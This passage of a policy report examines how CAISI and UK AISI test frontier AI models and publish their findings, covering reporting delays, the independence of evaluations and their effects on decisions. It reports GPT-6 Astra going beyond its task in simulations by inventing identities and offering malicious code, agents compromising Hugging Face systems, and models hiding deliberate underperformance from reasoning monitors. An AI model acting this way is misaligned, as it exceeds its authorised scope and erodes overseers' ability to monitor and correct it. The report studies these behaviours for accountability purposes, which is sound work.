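A system card's one advantage over a separate report is that it usually appears on the day of release, when customers are deciding whether to use the model. But the developer chooses which of the institute's findings to include and how to word them. It can also revise the card later, as OpenAI did six days after publishing the one for GPT-6 Astra. Developers sometimes print unflattering results, as in the GPT-5.5 card, but outsiders could judge how many they leave out only if the institute published its own version.

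Other findings are published without model names, as in the Trends Report and the May 2024 update. Readers can use these to follow the technology but not to check a claim about a particular product. Many more findings stay inside government. For example, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, in which experts from different agencies give feedback on national security tests, and does not publish their discussions.

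CAISI's partners sometimes publish too. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark produced through a partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a way to help government agencies judge the risk of using models in chemistry. A public benchmark lets other evaluators run their own tests, but it does not replace the government's results on unreleased models.

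### How long reports take

The joint report on Sonnet came out 28 days after the model, and the one on o1 came 13 days after that model. The 2026 delays in the table are counted from each model's launch, except for GPT-6 Astra, where the count starts from the date of its system card.

| Model | Evaluator | Released | Report published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both | 22 Oct 2024 | 19 Nov 2024 | 28 days |
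| o1 | Both | 5 Dec 2024 | 18 Dec 2024 | 13 days |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 16 Jun 2026 | 17 Jul 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | Both | 16 Jul 2026 | 23 Jul 2026 | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | 14 Aug 2026 | 17 Sep 2026 | 34 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, supply-chain attacks | UK AISI | 3 Sep 2026 | 28 Sep 2026 | 25 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | UK AISI | 3 Sep 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 89 days |

The institutes have not clearly become faster at publishing reports. Their quickest report was on Kimi K3, for which they ran only a few cyber tests and had the planned release of the weights as a deadline. UK AISI published its cyber results on GPT-5.5 in the same month the model was released.

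The 89 days for Zero Energy may partly reflect when the range was ready, so they may overstate how long UK AISI took to write up its findings. GPT-6.2 Astra is a better guide, because the institute finished testing it on 13 November and published 18 days later, on 1 December. But OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra's successor by the time readers learned that GPT-6 Astra could take over the network.

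A publication delay matters more to readers when the test took place before release. In 2024 the institutes already had their main findings on Sonnet when Anthropic launched it, and customers used the model for four weeks without seeing them. For a jailbreak, some delay is useful. Security researchers commonly report a software flaw privately to its maker and publish after a fix or a deadline, and in September 2025 UK AISI and the NCSC explored how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. A developer can block a known jailbreak in days, but it has no comparable fix for a model that is good at hacking. In that case, waiting helps only if the developer restricts access in the meantime.

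### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Senator Ted Budd makes the mildest proposal. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argues that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe models, and he cites the DeepSeek reports as his example. He accepts that the National Security Agency has an important role and wants it to work with CAISI.

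Other critics want the rules published as well as the results. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* warns that secrecy will weaken trust in the United States and abroad. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes burdensome regulation, also objects to the secrecy. Nolan quotes him calling the framework "behind-closed-doors", and he considers it a licensing regime in all but name.

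The main argument against fuller disclosure is that developers provide access voluntarily. If each test led to a critical report, they might offer less access, and the government would know less than it does now. This risk is serious in theory, but the British record so far offers little evidence of it. UK AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and OpenAI still gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic supplied unreleased models for the sabotage tests after the institutes had published the failure of Sonnet's safeguards. However, these are only two companies, and others may be less tolerant.

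Hazardous details and the need to keep test questions private are good reasons to leave things out of a report, but rarely good reasons to publish nothing. An institute can describe the type of task, the number of attempts and the result without printing the questions. Classified work is harder to report on, because even the choice of test might reveal what the government knows about an enemy. Outsiders can't judge how often this would happen, which is one reason to want another check on what is withheld, such as review by a congressional committee.

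Both institutes could take a much smaller step by publishing a register of completed tests, which could be limited to released models. For each model, it would give the version, the dates, the subjects tested and whether the safeguards were on. If an institute had published no results for a released model, readers could then check whether it had tested the model.

Even a register could reveal something about the withheld results. If UK AISI marked one model's biology results as "withheld" and published the next model's, readers would suspect that the first model was dangerous. The institute could avoid this by deciding in advance which subjects to withhold and withholding them for every model.

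## How much the reports add to developers' own testing

Developers also test their own models, often more extensively than a government institute can. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has more than 50 figures, on subjects from virology to browser exploits. An institute's report adds something if its tests could reveal a problem that the developer's tests would miss or that the developer would not publish.

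### Four kinds of independence

An evaluation can be independent of the developer in four respects: who chose the tasks, who supplied access to the model, who ran and scored the tests, and who decided what to publish. A developer that chooses the tasks may favour ones its model does well on. If it supplies access, testers may get a version that differs from the released one, as happened with o1 and with GPT-5.5's safeguards. A developer that scores its own tests may look harder for faults that lower the score than for faults that raise it. A developer that controls publication can leave out bad results.

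The table rates each main evaluation's independence from the company whose model it covers. "Probably" means that an institute published the results itself, but under an access agreement whose terms on publication are secret.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Access | Running and scoring | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra | No | No | No | No |
| Irregular on GPT-6 Astra | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
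| UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| UK AISI on Zero Energy | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| UK AISI on Mythos Preview | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| UK AISI's sabotage tests | Yes | No | Partly | Probably |
| Joint reports of 2024 | Yes | No | Partly | Probably |
| Joint assessment of Kimi K3 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

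Every evaluation of a closed model depends on the developer for access, so if the developer supplies a faulty version, all the outside testers may get the same wrong answer. The sabotage tests get "partly" for running and scoring because an Anthropic model played the user and simulated the workplace. The 2024 reports get the same rating because US AISI used an Anthropic model to grade Sonnet's harmful answers.

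CAISI's reports on Chinese open-weight models do best in the table, but the table leaves out two weaknesses. The GLM-5.2 report is independent of the model's developer, Z.ai, but not fully independent of Z.ai's competitors. CAISI notes that OpenAI developed two of the report's public benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience. CAISI also needed the American developers' help to run their models without outer filters. Whether the reports are independent of the US government is a separate question.

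### Why overlap matters

A second test adds less if it can go wrong in the same way as the first. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a new model can take over a well-secured network by itself. The developer reports that the model passed a relevant test. Capable models pass this test 80% of the time, and incapable ones pass it 20% of the time because some of the solutions have leaked into their training data.

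The *likelihood ratio* of a pass is therefore 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. For two tests with results $E_1$ and $E_2$, and the hypothesis $H$ that the model is capable, the rule is

$$\text{final odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \lnot H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \lnot H)}.$$

The last factor takes account of overlap, because it asks how surprising the second result is once the first is known.

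| Illustrative evidence | Ratio for the latest result | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | — | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Developer's test | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Developer's test, then the same test again | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Developer's test, then a partly overlapping one | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Developer's test, then an independent one | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Repeating the test doesn't address the concern about leaked solutions, because a model that passed thanks to a leak will pass again for the same reason. Repetition helps when a result might be due to luck, as when a second run of Cybench erased a one-task gap between two models.

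OpenAI suspects that a leak of this kind affected ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits. It reports that Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort and may have seen some of the old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and broke in with that. If CAISI ran the same 41 tasks and also got a very high score, readers would learn little. To address the leak problem, OpenAI also tested Astra on a new set of 20 flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

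When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it found that Z.ai had reported no results on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. CAISI's findings on all three were therefore new. Its coding findings mainly corrected a claim that Z.ai had already made.

### Two institutes on Mythos Preview

UK AISI's April report on Mythos Preview compares the model with other models on the institute's tasks, but doesn't compare the results with Anthropic's own tests. CAISI's July scores provide a second assessment, based on different tasks. Both expert-level scores in the table come from UK AISI's later report on GPT-5.5, which gives Mythos Preview 68.6%, while the April report gave it 73%.

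| Test | Evaluator | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level cyber tasks | UK AISI | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones, runs completed | UK AISI | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| CTF-Archive | CAISI | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| ExploitBench | CAISI | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The two institutes agree that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are close on capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead on both sets, but neither lead is large enough to be conclusive. Mythos Preview's 16.5-point lead on ExploitBench is stronger evidence of a real difference, because the standard error of the gap is only about six points even if each attempt captures either all 16 flags or none.

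CAISI's ExploitBench result gives some support to Anthropic's caution in limiting Mythos Preview to a small group while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone. It suggests that Mythos Preview was considerably better than GPT-5.5 at turning a known flaw into a working attack. The two models looked about equally dangerous on the British results alone.

Neither company could easily have made this comparison, since developers don't normally have access to a rival's model with the filters off. Being able to make such comparisons is one of the clearest advantages a government tester has over a developer, but CAISI published this one only as background to a report on a Chinese model.

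### Three testers on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI, Irregular and UK AISI all compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on cyber tasks. These are some of the main results:

| Tester | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reverse engineering of 262 programs, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| OpenAI | 22 targets modelled on its internal systems | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| Irregular | 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 86 solved | 34 solved |
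| Irregular | Ten multi-stage attacks, average success | 59% | 27% |
| UK AISI | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 runs | None |

All three testers used different tasks and found a large improvement, though its size varied. A flaw in any one test is therefore very unlikely to explain it. However, OpenAI supplied both models in all three cases.

The testers seem to disagree about the best-protected targets. OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack two hardened, widely used targets, a browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra escaped the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it gained full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

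Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra exploited a common browser, but only after Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox. Even then, the exploit worked only inside the affected process, so a complete attack would have needed a second flaw.

Differences in testing effort may explain much of this. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet. Irregular's finding may also rest on few attempts. Its hardest level, "Elite", has only seven challenges, and a model that solved none of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 35%. Irregular's difficulty levels are also only predictions, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved a larger share of the Hard challenges (17%) than of the Easy ones (14%).

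The main evidence that Astra can defeat hardened products therefore comes from OpenAI itself. The company had a good reason to withhold the products' names, since the flaws might still be unfixed, but outsiders cannot check the result without them. The products' makers could confirm it, because OpenAI reported the flaws to them.

OpenAI also summarised Irregular's results in its system card. The figures match those Irregular published, and OpenAI included the finding about hardened targets. This is some evidence that OpenAI reports outside results accurately, at least when the tester is free to publish them too.

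### Where UK AISI found what OpenAI had not

The British tests added most to OpenAI's own testing of Astra's behaviour. The overview of OpenAI's card describes Astra as better aligned and better at staying within its authorised scope than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI bases this claim partly on a test that followed an incident in which its agents, working on a cyber benchmark called ExploitGym, compromised systems belonging to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In the test, OpenAI gave its models the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted an easier target outside the task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

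UK AISI tested much the same question with a different scenario. It simulated a hard cyber challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the task, for example by inventing identities and offering malicious code to an open-source project. It often asked the user for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies.

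The two results can both be right, because OpenAI's test covers only two planted services. UK AISI warns that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and that the result would be much weaker evidence about real use if Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real. Even so, UK AISI found the problem because it wrote a different test, and another test like OpenAI's would probably have produced another zero.

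It also found that the number of runs with this behaviour fell to 2 out of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out the internet, which users can do in their own instructions.

OpenAI published these findings in the card, apparently on the day of release, since the change log doesn't mention adding them later. That was 25 days before UK AISI's own post. However, the card's overview leaves them out, so a customer who read only the overview would have believed that Astra stays within its scope.

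UK AISI's results and OpenAI's own tests both suggest that Astra would be harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, a conclusion unflattering to OpenAI. Developers and evaluators monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning. UK AISI found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra also followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like in 93% of samples, up from 48% for Sol. When OpenAI told the models to underperform on a set of questions and hide it, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra.

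This finding also affects the value of other evaluations. If several testers rely on written reasoning to detect deliberate underperformance, a model that can keep it out of that reasoning might go undetected by all of them, even if they are otherwise independent.

The institute had little time for this work. It could not complete its monitoring tests with agents. In long simulated cyber runs, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's service should have provided were missing. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had access to the model for three days.

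The card reports no test of Astra's safeguards by UK AISI, which had found universal jailbreaks in both previous releases, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, including in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that four private companies found no jailbreak in Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The safeguards may well be better, since OpenAI had strengthened them, but the card doesn't show whether UK AISI could still break them.

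### What Zero Energy adds to the "Critical" rating

OpenAI announced Astra's "Critical" cybersecurity rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, two days before release. UK AISI published its Zero Energy results exactly three months later, so the report cannot have influenced the original rating.

Zero Energy fills a gap in the evidence because it is a larger test of the second of the rating's two criteria, a new kind of attack carried out from start to finish. Most of OpenAI's own cyber tests concern the first, attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened systems. For the second, OpenAI relies mainly on Irregular's ten scenarios in its system card. Zero Energy used a network where nobody had planted an attack route.

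OpenAI did not need this result, because meeting either criterion is enough for the rating. But its strongest evidence on the first criterion comes from two unnamed products, and a reader might reasonably doubt that two count as "many". The British result gives that reader a separate reason to accept the rating, though how good a reason depends on how hardened Zero Energy was.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures matter here, because a range that every model could solve would have a likelihood ratio of one and add nothing.

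By December, readers already had OpenAI's tests and Irregular's, so they learned less from the result than they would have in September. In the earlier illustration, an independent result with a ratio of 4 raised the probability from 50% to 80%, but a second such result would raise it only to 94%.

The result is also weak evidence of whether OpenAI is ahead of other developers, because UK AISI tested only OpenAI's models. UK AISI expects to test other companies' models on the range in future.

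### Effects on decisions

An institute's report can also matter by changing what someone does. The table lists the clearest candidates.

| Decision | Possible cause | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 | OpenAI's own tests and the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI's word, and no institute report is involved |
| OpenAI changed the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | UK AISI's jailbreaks | OpenAI's word for GPT-5.5; several rounds of British tests for GPT-5.6 |
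| The NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences | Zero Energy | The agency's own statement |
| UK AISI wrote the supply-chain test | Cases such as its own incident in July | UK AISI's word |
| Members of Congress sought to ban DeepSeek from government devices | CAISI's first DeepSeek report | One sponsor's hope that the report would help |

OpenAI's delay of Astra is the most consequential decision on the list. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. OpenAI was more cautious in August, saying only that it believed Astra might have reached that level. At that point, it described testing by government agencies as still to come. It used the delay to strengthen its protections, and held back some large training runs, one of them until 28 August.

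Private government advice could have contributed to the delay without any public record of it. But based on the published evidence, a developer's internal testing led to a larger change than any institute report has.

The jailbreak fixes are the best evidence that an institute has changed a product. The testing clearly led OpenAI to work on its safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final fix for GPT-5.5, and nobody has shown how much harder the safeguards are to defeat as a result of the changes.

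The supply-chain finding had no visible effect on Astra's release. Where the card presents the finding, OpenAI describes no change made in response. OpenAI did add a system that watches for unauthorised actions, but attributes this to lessons from the Hugging Face incident and from its own internal use of the model.

The NCSC's advice, which Constantin also reported, is the only government action on the list that clearly followed from a report. Organisations are free to ignore the advice. The NCSC had helped review the range's design, so its reaction is not an independent endorsement of the test.

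In June 2026, the US government took a much stronger measure by putting export controls on two Anthropic models. CAISI hasn't published an evaluation of either model, so the public can't tell whether test results prompted the controls.

### Government as tester

A government tester has interests of its own. CAISI has an explicit duty to promote American AI, and the commerce secretary used its DeepSeek report for that purpose. This duty is more likely to bias CAISI's choice of which models to report on than its scores, which have sometimes favoured Chinese models.

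The British government has conflicting interests. Alarming results make UK AISI look more necessary, which could encourage it to stress danger. But it also depends on developers for access to their next models, which gives it a reason to word criticism gently. It has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and has done a joint study with Anthropic.

Its reports on OpenAI and Anthropic show few signs of this. The supply-chain post puts the unwelcome finding in its title. Google is harder to judge because UK AISI's list shows no report devoted to a Google model. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British ministers have more of a stake in its reputation than in OpenAI's, but lack of time or access could explain the missing report equally well.

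UK AISI also published a detailed account of its own failure in July, when agents under test acted against real people. This is evidence of its honesty, but the evidence is weaker because GitHub and some of the people targeted already knew about parts of the incident.

Government has some advantages against these risks. Staff with security clearance can learn how hostile states and criminals operate, and design tests based on what they learn. In 2024, the National Security Agency helped US AISI, and the NCSC later advised on Zero Energy. The public cannot judge how much this expertise improves the tests, because the most sensitive parts stay secret.

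Private tasks are also useful, but companies can write their own. Irregular tests models against current commercial products and reports the flaws the models find to the manufacturers, which goes further than either institute's published work.

Having no product to sell is a clearer advantage. Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3 may be accurate, but Anthropic gains customers if companies avoid Chinese models. Irregular doesn't sell a competing model, though it works closely with the developers it assesses. Its Astra report thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security and does not mention who paid for the work. Taxpayers fund UK AISI, so OpenAI could stop cooperating with it but could not cut its funding.
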